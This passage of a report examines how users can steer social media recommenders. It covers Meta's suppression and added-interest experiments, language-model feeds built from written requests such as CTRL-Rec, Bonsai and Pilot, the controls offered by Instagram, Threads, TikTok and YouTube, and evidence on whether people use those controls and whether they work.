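Suppression also has to cover every source of candidates. The system can add painting content with a few extra searches, but its ordinary searches keep returning reality TV because the person's embeddings still reflect past viewing. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the list shows only part of what the recommender has learned, and deleting an entry doesn't erase the rest.

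Before the suppression experiment, Meta filtered out retrieved videos in clusters linked to a suppressed interest. If a user suppressed reality TV, a clip from a dating show could still get through if it was in a celebrity gossip cluster. The new method keeps this filter and also lowers the rank of ordinary recommendations similar to the suppressed interest. Demotion does less damage than removal when the similarity is misleading, as it might be for a documentary about how producers make reality shows.

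In a randomised comparison with the filter alone, the new method lowered the share of suppressed interests that reappeared in recommendations:

| Time after suppression | Relative fall in reappearance |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

These are relative changes, and the paper gives no starting rates. If 50% of suppressed interests had reappeared on the first day with the old filter, the new method would have reduced this to about 44%. A starting rate of 10% would have fallen to 8.8%. The measure also does not count how many clips appear, so a fall from twenty reality-TV clips to one would not count as an improvement.

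The effect of the old filter is unknown because, when Meta switched it off in the removal study, it measured only whether people received content about the interests they had added.

Training adds a further difficulty because sequential recommenders are good at learning what people like but often neglect negative feedback (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*). *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by developers of a news recommender, reports that likes and dislikes are difficult to represent in the same user embedding. CLEAR avoids this problem by storing suppressions outside the embedding, but it then has to apply them to candidates chosen by models that may not have learned the dislike.

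Outside researchers have tested suppression on TikTok, which relies on reactions to individual videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on simulated phones. They had some accounts watch videos on one topic, then copied that viewing history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no such history.

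Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Accounts objected to a topic for 200 videos, after which some began watching it again and others kept objecting. In 11 trials, accounts that had objected by skipping received significantly more of the topic if they resumed watching than if they kept objecting. The same was true in 5 trials for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

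CLEAR's edit precedence should prevent some of these returns. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who had given up betting would probably want the suppression to last, but someone who had regained an interest in cooking would have to remember to lift it. Each TikTok account had only one interest throughout, so a real person's feed might behave differently.

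A control can also work in one part of a service and not another. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, 2024) reports tests in which "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations on average but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

Another approach sets a limit on unwanted content in advance. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses conformal risk control, which chooses a cutoff from past data to keep the expected share of unwanted items below that limit. A stricter limit means trading off the number of recommendations against their usefulness. Users would understand such a limit more easily than a relative fall of 11.8%, but it still depends on people reporting what they don't want.

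### More likes and less viewing

Guo and colleagues found that Reels users who added interests liked the matching videos more often than their other recommendations, but spent less time on them. These users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. Through the content controls, they gave 6.44 positive responses for every negative one on matching videos, compared with 2.95 on other videos. But the share of videos they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher for matching videos, and they spent 10% less time on each.

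This comparison was not randomised, so it does not show that adding an interest reduces viewing. Painting videos may be shorter than the others, and roughly an eighth of the matching videos may be off topic. The system also promotes some videos that the ordinary ranker would have placed lower. The matching recommendations did better on every measure than videos people opened through Instagram Search, with 1.9 times the like rate, 8.4 points fewer quick skips and 26% more viewing time. However, people often glance through several search results to find the one they want, so search videos are an easier standard to beat.

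A 10% drop in viewing time per video could matter to a company that optimises for viewing. If people watch the same number of videos and matching videos make up 5% of the feed, total viewing time is 0.5% lower than in a feed of only the other recommendations. If matching videos make up 20%, it is 2% lower. For comparison, Google's personas raised watch time by only 0.04%. Guo and colleagues don't report whether people with added interests spend less time on Instagram overall, or whether they return more often.

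The recommender also trains on the skips. If its ranking models give more weight to skips than to likes, they may learn to show fewer painting videos just as the temporary boosts expire. Replenishment can add more of these videos, but only while Meta keeps supplying a topic that its own ranker would show less often.

Shorter viewing does not necessarily mean worse recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that asked people how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and in a test with more than 10 million users it increased total engagement by 5.2% and improved retention. The survey respondents were judging a video they had just seen, whereas someone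 who adds "painting" states an interest in advance and may still prefer something else late at night.

News feeds show a similar conflict. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own feeds, and these feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

Acting on dislikes may fit better with a company's interest in viewing time. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that a system that models the reasons for negative feedback raised average watch time by 6.2% and cut quick skips by 9.4% on a commercial video platform. Removing videos that people skip leaves more room for ones they watch. But a person may suppress reality TV because they watch too much of it, and their viewing may well fall if the edit works.

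## Feeds directed by written requests

Written requests let users say what they want in their own words, rather than correct a list of interests the system has inferred. Meta's Threads accepts such requests, and researchers have tried them on films, a question-and-answer site and social media posts.

Suppose someone writes "more local news, nothing that makes me angry". A recommender has to turn this short sentence into four different instructions:

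| Words | What they ask for | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| "local news" | A topic and a place | Topic labels and the user's location |
| "more" | A larger share of the feed | A decision about how much is enough |
| "makes me angry" | A mood in the reader | A judgement of each post for this reader |
| "nothing" | A ban | A filter, since posts with lowered scores can still appear |

The topic is the easiest part, because a service can label each post once and use the label for everyone, with some errors. It could label tone the same way, but the user objected to their own anger, not the author's. A filter based on tone could let through a calm report that infuriates the user because the council is closing a library they visit every week, and it could hide a furious rant about a referee that would amuse them. The system therefore has to judge each post against what it knows about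 the user. It also has to guess whether they would want to hear about the library anyway, and whether the ban covers the whole feed or only the news.

### A cheap copy of a language model's judgement

The most direct method is to ask a language model how well each item fits the request. With ten million items, each new request would require ten million model queries. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead trained a scorer that imitates the model's answers using much less compute.

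They used films from MovieLens. One language model made up requests of ten kinds, including passing moods, standing rules and precise conditions such as 1990s horror without zombies. Another model rated how well randomly chosen films fitted each request, from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't take its single most likely answer, but averaged all five according to the probability it gave each one:

rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

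If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 4.2. The researchers produced 220,000 examples this way. They then trained two embedding models, f and g, so that a dot product comes close to the language model's judgement:

fit ≈ f(user, request) · g(item)

The system computes g for every item in advance, so each request requires only one new embedding, which the system compares with the stored ones. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, with ten million items and 1,000 requests at once, this would be at least 100 million times more efficient than running the language model on each item. The method takes little enough computation to use at the retrieval stage, so a request can bring in items that the ordinary system would not have retrieved.

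The last step adds the fit to the usual score, which is a weighted sum of predictions such as the chance of a like:

final score = usual score + w × fit

The weight w sets how much the request counts. A weighted sum suits a preference like "more local news" better than a ban like "nothing that makes me angry", because an infuriating post can still reach the top if its usual score is high enough. The paper mentions filtering by a threshold as an alternative.

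In the experiments, blending ranks worked better than adding the raw scores. The researchers ranked all the films once by the usual score and once by fit with the request, then combined each film's two positions. For their user study, they set w, the weight on fit, to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, the usual ranking gets only 0.005, but even this can matter in a catalogue of about 87,000 films. A film that is 10th for fit and 30,000th in the usual ranking gets 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 30,000, or about 160. A film that is 100th for fit and 500th in the usual ranking gets 102, which places it higher because lower totals are better. So a person's history can still decide between films that all fit the request well.

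### Nineteen film enthusiasts

The study involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus a box for written requests. The first four measures below are average answers on a seven-point scale.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
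| Ability to express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" clicks were not statistically significant. One participant knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't match it to a genre. Another began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for.

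These results show that people like having a text box when the alternative is two crude filters, but not how well the method would work for a news feed. Most of the films were well known, so the language model's training data probably included text about them, but it wouldn't include a post about last night's council meeting. A feed also needs a steady supply of matching items, and a small town's news would run out of them. This happened with films when the researchers asked for ones with a green ogre, and the system returned two *Shrek* films and then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, which have no green ogre.

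CTRL-Rec also scores one item at a time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle requests about the whole list, such as making half of it one type of film. Taken literally, "more local news" is also a request about the whole list, because whether there is enough local news for the user depends on what else is in the feed.

### Requests that have to last

A request about a feed has to persist and fit in with later ones, unlike a request for a film to watch tonight. In Meta's Shape Your Feed, a language model merges each new request into a written profile. Xu and colleagues write that the model combines similar requests, gives more emphasis to recurring topics, removes statements that contradict each other, and adds related interests. Adding interests goes beyond what the user wrote. If a user asks for local news and the model adds local politics, the feed may include posts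 that make that user angry.

The system treats a dislike as a ban by giving matching posts negative scores, which put them below its cutoff. This works only when the model detects the match. In the human-labelled test described earlier, the model missed some real matches, and about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong.

The model has to be fast because the feed can't load until the scoring is finished. Meta uses a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, trained first on the judgements of larger models and then partly on users' reactions. It scores all the candidates together in about a third of a second. A version almost nine times as large, without this training, found only 49% of the matches and was too slow to use.

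*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping the user's instructions in an editable log, with "up" and "down" controls beside each one. If "nothing that makes me angry" had removed the news from a user's feed, the user could turn that instruction down without changing the others. A log stays closer to what the user wrote than a merged profile does, but the user would have to sort out contradictions between old and new instructions.

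### Filtering by written rules

Some people want to keep their feed as it is, apart from a few things that upset them. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension for these users. It checks every recommendation on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, against rules in ordinary language and hides any that break a rule. Users can write the rules themselves or work them out in conversation with a chatbot.

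One participant found that Zhihu had mistakenly inferred an interest in relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. She wrote a rule to filter out the subject, then found that it also hid parts of a novel she liked. She added an exception for novels, which she could hardly have known she would need.

Twenty-four people used the tool for a week. Afterwards each labelled ten randomly chosen posts that it had hidden and ten that it had left, or 480 in all. They agreed with 72.1% of the removals. Liu and colleagues also report that the filter caught 84.4% of the unwanted posts, but this is too optimistic. Hidden posts made up half of the labelled sample, whereas the tool hid only 124 of the 1,093 posts that the average participant received. Applying the error rates from the sample to those totals gives a different result:

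| | Unwanted | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden (124) | 89 | 35 |
| Left in the feed (969) | 129 | 840 |

By this estimate, the filter caught 89 of 218 unwanted posts, or about 41%. In a week, the user would still see 129 posts they had tried to avoid and would lose 35 they might have liked.

The rules also took work. On average, each participant added about ten rules during the week, revised rules about twelve times, and exchanged 35 messages with the chatbot. Three complained about having to review many rules to decide which should be active. Still, all 24 preferred the tool to Zhihu's own "Not Interested" button.

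### Choosing from 78 values

People who can't describe what they want may still recognise it on a list. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) collected 145 values from six published lists, including three classics from psychology. It removed values that no one could judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts. The remaining 78 include "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Equality".

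Alexandria is a browser extension for X. It gathers about 70 posts from the user's For You feed, and a language model rates how strongly each expresses the values the user has chosen: 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension ranks the posts by

score = rating₁ × weight₁ + rating₂ × weight₂ + …

For example, the person who wants calm local news might set "Knowledge" to 1 and "Cheerful" to 0.5. A report on the library closure, rated 2 for knowledge and 0 for cheerfulness, scores 2. A post about the village fair, rated 1 for each, scores 1.5 and ranks second. Different weights could put the fair first, but the library report would still be in the feed. The extension also can't add local news that X didn't supply.

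The language model's ratings were 0.45 points away from the average of five human raters, while each person's rating was 0.61 points away from the average of the other four. The model therefore judges a post about as well as a typical rater, but the ratings measure what people see in a post, not how it will make a particular reader feel.

In an experiment with 257 people, 44 were given all 78 values and the others were given one of the six original lists. Those with the full library set a weight for 49% of the values on average, or about 38 separate choices. The researchers see this as evidence that people need a large library. In a separate interview study, ten of twelve people preferred the full library to a single list. Reading it also helped some of them notice preferences they hadn't thought about. One saw "Obedient", thought of "trad wife" videos, and realised she didn't want them.

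### Building a feed on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders create feeds that appear in its app, so a user there can replace the platform's ranking completely. Earlier tools such as SkyFeed and Graze require the user to assemble filters and keywords. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, let people start from a written description, which the system turns into a feed in four stages:

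- Planning: a language model suggests accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds, along with a list of what to include and limit. The user can edit all of these.
- Sourcing: the system collects up to 100 posts from each source, then looks for new ones every half hour.
- Curation: a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the stated preferences. Posts that the user never wants to see get 0, and the system removes them.
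- Ranking: the system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user picks from four presets.

With this design, "more local news" would affect which accounts the system reads, and "nothing that makes me angry" would become a rule it applies to every post. Choosing the "Trending" preset could work against that rule. Bonsai measures popularity as likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies, and angry posts tend to attract replies, so the preset might move up infuriating posts that the language model had failed to remove.

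Seven people checked posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the users' written preferences. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% (three or four in every 50) to be content the user had asked not to see.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant and toxic posts. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found tiring. They expected more from a feed they had designed themselves, and wanted to know why a post had appeared. Their comments suggested a mix of written instructions and ordinary engagement-based ranking.

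### More controls without more effort

*Pilot*, another feed builder for Bluesky, shows how people use written requests alongside other controls. Goyal and colleagues first gave seven people filters and adjustable weights but no text box. Most used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree, much like the difference between "nothing" and "more". One avoided filters for fear of missing something.

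Ten others then compared three versions, each with all the controls of the one before:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A | Buttons for reacting to a post |
| B | Keyword and author filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences |
| C | Topics inferred by a language model, adjustable weights, reasons for each post's position and a history of changes |

In *Pilot*, a language model turns a request into rules for the user to review, and a fixed formula ranks the feed. The user can see exactly what the system will do, but a criterion like "makes me angry" has to be translated into topics, words or authors, which will fit it only loosely.

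Several participants found a simpler version more demanding than one with more features. A button records that a person disliked a post but not why, and seven participants saw the system infer the wrong reason. Participants trusted controls whose effects they could see and undo. When they had all the controls, they reacted to posts while reading and opened the list of stored preferences later to check and correct it.

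Those quick reactions cause problems later, which Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt". Someone who mutes "council" after one infuriating post may wonder a month later why the local news has disappeared. The more rules a person has, the harder it is to find the one responsible.

### What people fail to mention

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that an "articulation gap" keeps custom feeds from becoming more common. People tend to name a broad topic and expect the system to handle the rest. They forget to exclude things that would bother them and seldom mention what makes a post worth reading. A person who asks for funny posts may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand.

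To remedy this, the researchers have a language model interview the user, one question at a time. The interview begins with the purpose of the feed, moves on to topics and borderline cases, and ends with qualities such as tone. For the request about local news, it might ask whether the user wants to act on the news or just keep up with it, whether crime counts, and whether a calm report of bad news is acceptable. After each answer the user rates the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then writes a specification that the user can correct.

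In one example, a participant had asked for unbiased, reliable and well-sourced news. After the interview, the specification called for news about the United States in a calm tone, with brief background and a link to the source. It gave no points to rumours presented as fact and marked posts down for sensational wording, heavy jargon or too many numbers.

The system applies the specification in two passes, first removing irrelevant posts and then scoring the rest for quality. When the researchers tried doing both in one prompt, posts on excluded topics got high scores because they met the user's other wishes. Similarly, an infuriating article could score highly for being excellent local journalism, even if the user had asked not to see infuriating posts.

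Popowski and colleagues tested the interviews on 400 people. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description after reading advice that covered the same points. Each person compared the two resulting feeds without knowing their order, rating the top twenty posts in each.

After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their original description, and 23% had no preference. The people who had only read the advice were split almost evenly between their two feeds. Advice on what to think about was therefore not enough, and people benefited from specific questions with examples. The interview helped most when the first description left out the person's particular tastes.

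This is the best evidence that a system can take over some of the work of specifying what users want, though nearly four in ten of the people with a preference still chose the feed based on their own unaided description. Mental effort and frustration did not increase significantly, but participants were paid for a session of about 40 minutes, and someone who opens an app to relax may be less patient. The user also has to check a specification far longer than anything they wrote. Some of its preferences may exist only because the interviewer brought them up; few people, for example, would say they like clickbait if asked.

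The test used a fixed collection of up to 20,000 posts, and participants judged the feeds immediately, so it can't show whether they would still want the same things a month later. Popowski and colleagues note that people often discover a preference only when they see a post that provokes it. The reader of local news may not know that library closures make them angry until they see a post about one. An interview can give such a feed a better start, but the user still needs a quick way to object to a post and say why.

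## What users do with the controls

Popowski and colleagues paid people to spend about 40 minutes working out what they wanted from a feed. Instagram and YouTube users get no payment for this and first have to learn that a control exists. By December 2026, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook, Threads and TikTok all had one. The effect of these controls depends on how many people use them and how much the feed then changes. People's sense of control is a poor guide to either.

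### Topic lists on Instagram and Facebook

Instagram opened Your Algorithm, its editable list of interests, to US users of the Reels tab on 10 December 2025. It extended the feature to Explore on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, by which time the feature was available worldwide in English. According to Instagram, one list now covers all three places, so removing a topic in Reels also removes it in Explore. On Explore, people can also add or remove interests using a row of topic buttons at the top of the page.

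Since June, a post that Instagram recommends because of a listed interest can carry a label such as "From Running". Users can tap the label to see related posts or change the interest. The label doesn't prove that the listed interest led to the recommendation, since the ordinary recommender also finds running videos.

Facebook got a similar feature on 13 October 2026, according to *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026), published the same day. Every post has a menu with the options "Interested", "Not interested" and "Your algorithm". According to *Hate your Facebook feed?* (The Blaze, 2026), the last option opens a page with a list of interests and a list of dislikes. Facebook may have already filled in part of these lists for frequent users. The Blaze article warns that Meta will also learn from the entries which ads a person is likely to click, but it gives no source.

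### Requests on Threads, TikTok and YouTube

Threads takes requests from users instead of showing them a list. Meta launched this feature, Dear Algo, on 11 February 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change. This works well for a request about a basketball game but much less well for a request to see fewer posts about divorce, since the user's followers can read it.

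Meta later added a private version, Your Algo, in which people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. An expiry date prevents the "preference debt" that Goyal and colleagues found, where old rules keep shaping a feed after the user has forgotten them. But a person who always wants less stressful news has to repeat the request about 52 times a year, even with the longest setting. The effect may outlast the request when people engage with many of the requested posts. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that this engagement should also train the main algorithm to keep showing them. A request for less of something leaves fewer posts to engage with, so it probably trains the algorithm less.

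TikTok's Manage Topics menu has sliders for about a dozen broad subjects, such as sports, travel and nature. Moving a slider changes how often a subject appears but doesn't remove it. To remove a subject, people can list words to filter out, and since 2025 TikTok has used AI to catch related words. The sliders cover the same subjects for everyone, so they don't show a viewer that TikTok has inferred an interest in, say, restoring old tractors.

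YouTube's version creates separate feeds. On 22 October 2026, YouTube announced custom feeds, which NDTV Profit's *YouTube Gets A New Look* (2026) describes as saved searches that also accept a type of content or a mood. YouTube updates each feed as new videos appear. Sharma's *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed* (2026) reports that people can keep three feeds, or eight with YouTube Premium.

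Creating a custom feed on YouTube doesn't immediately change the main Home feed, but videos watched in the custom feed join the person's ordinary history and may influence Home from there. Google's *Create & manage your custom feed on YouTube Home*, a help page from the earlier trial, gives the example of a feed of guided meditations under ten minutes. Someone whose Home feed is full of prank videos can build a calm feed like this alongside it, but doing so doesn't tell YouTube that the pranks are unwanted.

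| Control | What people can change | How long it lasts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Inferred topics and topics they add | Until they change it | Feed, Reels and Explore |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public request | Three days | Threads feed |
| Your Algo (Threads) | A private request | One, three or seven days | Threads feed |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Sliders for broad subjects | Until they change it | For You feed |
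| Custom feeds (YouTube) | A written description | In the trial, until 30 days without use | A separate feed |

Of the five, only Your Algorithm shows users what the system has inferred about them. The other four give users some control over what is recommended, but don't show these inferences.

### Posts from people they follow

The most common request is for posts from accounts the user follows, which Your Algorithm doesn't accept. When a reporter for Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* typed "posts from people I follow", the app found no results. The feature takes subjects such as "rescue dogs" but not sources. Later in June, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed prototypes that would make the list easier to reach, and the most popular comments under his post again asked for posts from followed accounts, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make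 algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Comments come from people who care enough to write them, so they don't show how common the wish is among all users.

Instagram has a feed of followed accounts, but in France the app goes back to the algorithmic feed each time it opens, according to Clubic's *Meta propose un fil sans recommandations aux ados américains*. Meta's *User Control* also lists a Friends tab on Facebook and custom feeds on Threads that can follow specific people. YouTube's October redesign moved subscriptions from their own tab to a section at the top of Home. YouTube presents this as quicker access, but Pathak (2026), in *YouTube's redesign brings one annoying change, but I found a workaround*, complains that it removed useful filters and made it harder to reach the channels he had chosen.

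Mosseri gave Instagram's reasons in 2024 remarks quoted by Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*. He said the company had tested a default feed of followed accounts several times. Some people were happy with it and others forgot they had it. On average, people in the tests used Instagram less and less and reported being less satisfied. Their friends then received fewer likes and comments and used the app less too.

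For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so removing personalised ranking doesn't necessarily improve a feed.

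Mosseri gave no figures for his claim about satisfaction, which is also an average over everyone in the tests. If some people were happy with the feed, a setting that only they switched on could serve them without making anyone else less satisfied, except through its effect on their friends.

### Mosseri's case for legible ranking

Mosseri published his argument for Your Algorithm on Threads in June 2026, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces the post. He begins by saying that users could once shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but "that tool quietly stopped working" as platforms turned to recommendations. TikTok built its main feed on recommendations from the beginning, YouTube switched to them in 2016, and X and Threads did so in 2023. Instagram put recommendations at the end of the feed in 2020 and mixed them into it a year later.

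He doesn't want to reverse this. Recommendations help unknown creators find an audience, and friends now share personal moments in stories and private messages, so a feed of friends' posts would have little to show. He objects that the system learns from what people tap and watch but gives them no way to tell it what they want. He thinks this is part of why people feel uneasy about social media.

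Mosseri writes, "You can't have agency over a system that lacks an interface you understand." In a ranking system's embeddings, a photo of an outfit worn by the actor Colman Domingo lies near a menswear video by his stylist, and both lie near the topic "men's fashion", but until recently the system had only coordinates, with no names for the clusters. Language models can now name them, so Instagram can show people the interests it has inferred, and people can respond. Mosseri says Instagram is starting with topics and working on letting users ask for particular people, moods and types of content.

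Cybersmile (2026), a foundation that campaigns for users' control over their feeds, welcomed the post as part of a public acknowledgement of its concerns.

Two steps in the argument are weaker than the others. First, naming a cluster makes a profile readable, but it doesn't make the ranking respond to edits. Meta needed extra searches, score boosts and reserved positions for that. Second, Instagram's controls over subjects don't restore the control people used to have over which accounts they saw. Adding "travel" doesn't help a user who misses a cousin's holiday photos.

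Readable lists of inferred interests are also older than Mosseri's account suggests. In 2018, Facebook was already showing people a list of the interests it had inferred for advertising. Language models have since made it possible to name almost any cluster and to accept requests in people's own words.

### The reply that nobody will bother

Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, published on the day of the June launch, predicts that "People won't use it, of course". It argues that people want convenience and have come to expect apps to work out their interests from what they do. It also argues that giving users real control over AI recommendations would be out of character for Meta, because those recommendations drive the growth in engagement across its apps. The article concludes that Meta is betting few people will edit their topics, and that the feature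 works more as reassurance than as a practical tool.

Neither the article nor Instagram's announcements include usage figures. Meta's delivery results describe people who had already added an interest. They don't show how many people added one.

Mosseri's prototypes are some evidence against the idea that the company is betting on users ignoring the list. One lets people pull down the main feed to open the list, another adds a prompt when they swipe up on a reel, and a third puts "more" and "less" buttons under each reel. A company that hoped nobody would find the list would have little reason to try these. But he cautioned that some of them might not work, and a prototype is a much smaller commitment than a change to the default feed.

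The best figures on uptake are for a simpler control, YouTube's "Not interested" button. For his 2024 tests of YouTube's buttons, Liu also surveyed 300 American adults who used the site, and 44% didn't know this button existed. Of those who did know, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of the whole sample. People's memories of using a button are unreliable, and the survey didn't measure how often they used it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people don't want to make any effort.

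A button takes one tap, but users have to open, read and correct a topic list, so fewer people probably use the list. Facebook's advertising list suggests that few people find such a page by themselves. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Pew Research Center, 2019) reports that 74% of American Facebook users did not know the company kept a list of their interests and traits until the researchers directed them to it.

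The control could still be useful to the people who find it, even if few do. Suppose 5% of Instagram's users add an interest, and matching videos make up a tenth of what they see. Only one video in 200 across the app would then match an added interest, and some of those would have appeared anyway. Meta's total viewing time would barely change, but someone who added "painting" would see a visible difference in their feed. Social Media Today could therefore be right about the average feed even though edits worked in Meta's experiments.

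### Satisfied with a control that does nothing

Better evidence supports the charge that the controls mainly reassure people. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built an experimental social media feed where some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results weren't what they expected, people often blamed themselves, even with the random settings.

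People can't easily tell whether a feed control works because they never see the feed they would have had without it. Someone who moves a slider towards "friends" and then sees three posts by friends will probably credit the slider.

The researchers also asked how people managed their real feeds. Using the platforms' own settings made little difference to satisfaction, and people often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly past things they didn't want. This fits the view that most people would rather shape their feeds through behaviour than through menus, although they may have learned to do so because the menus were poor.

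A high satisfaction score is weak evidence that a control works. When film enthusiasts in Carroll and colleagues' study could type requests into a box, they felt far better able to express their preferences, but they marked hardly any more of the recommended films "Interested". The clearest change was that the recommendations included fewer films they had already watched.

When Xu and colleagues at Meta gave people preference buttons that weren't connected to the ranking, the feed did not significantly improve. They measured how people responded to posts, while Vaccaro and colleagues asked people how they felt. A control that does nothing could reassure a platform's users, but the platform should not expect them to dismiss fewer posts.

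### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Comparing feeds avoids the problem with satisfaction scores. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Firefox browser, compared feeds for *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using a browser extension that 22,722 volunteers had installed. The extension recorded more than 500 million recommended videos.

The extension added a button to YouTube that people could press to reject a video. Depending on the group a person had been randomly assigned to, the extension then sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" signal, or, for the control group, nothing. Because everyone pressed the same button, differences between the groups could not come from people choosing different buttons for different kinds of video. Researchers labelled pairs of videos as similar or not, then trained a model to find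 later recommendations that resembled the rejected ones.

| What the extension sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 videos the control group received that resembled ones it had rejected, the "Not interested" group received 89. Mozilla also surveyed people about YouTube's controls, and more than a third of those who had used the controls felt they made no difference.

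YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. The objection has some force, since a person who rejects one video about a football club may be tired of that video and not of football, and Mozilla's measure would still count the next football video as a failure. But users can't tell from the button how much it covers. Listing topics by name would remove this ambiguity, because a person who deletes "football" from the list has specified exactly what to exclude.

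Liu reported a far higher figure, 88%, for the same "Not interested" button. He used automated accounts that first watched videos on a single topic and then tried to get rid of it, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing and rejected whatever annoyed them. YouTube may also have changed the button between the two studies. Liu's results show that the button can work when the unwanted topic is clear, although Mozilla's show that it did little for ordinary people at the time. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts also had one interest each, so they are closer to Liu's accounts than to Mozilla's volunteers.

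The same approach could test Your Algorithm without Meta's help. Mozilla's extension works only in a browser, and people mostly use Instagram as a phone app, but Kaplan and colleagues ran their accounts on simulated phones. An auditor could give two accounts the same history, suppress "reality TV" on one of them, and compare the feeds over several weeks. The histories would need to contain many interests to better represent real users.

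### What people made of Facebook's lists

In September 2018, Pew asked 963 adult Facebook users to open the page that listed the interests Facebook used for advertising, and then to answer questions about it. Facebook had generated some material for 88% of them. Of all respondents, 59% said the categories reflected their real interests and 27% said they were not very or not at all accurate, so about two-thirds of those with a list thought it fitted them.

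Meta's reviewers later judged that about 88.5% of the entries on their Instagram lists were accurate. The two figures measure different things, because Pew asked each person about the whole list and Meta asked about single entries. A person might find eight of ten entries correct and still call the list inaccurate if the other two were embarrassing.

After seeing the list Facebook had compiled about them for advertisers, 51% of Pew's respondents were not comfortable with the company compiling it. People may mind less about a list that serves their own feed. Mosseri expects readable signals to make people feel that they are shaping their experience, but some will first discover how much the system has inferred about them.

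An accurate list can also fail to explain what people see. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook ads aimed at volunteers, so they knew the exact targeting criteria. They compared these with the explanations Facebook gave the volunteers under "Why am I seeing this?". Apart from basic details such as age and location, an explanation named at most one of the advertiser's criteria, apparently the one that applied to the most people.

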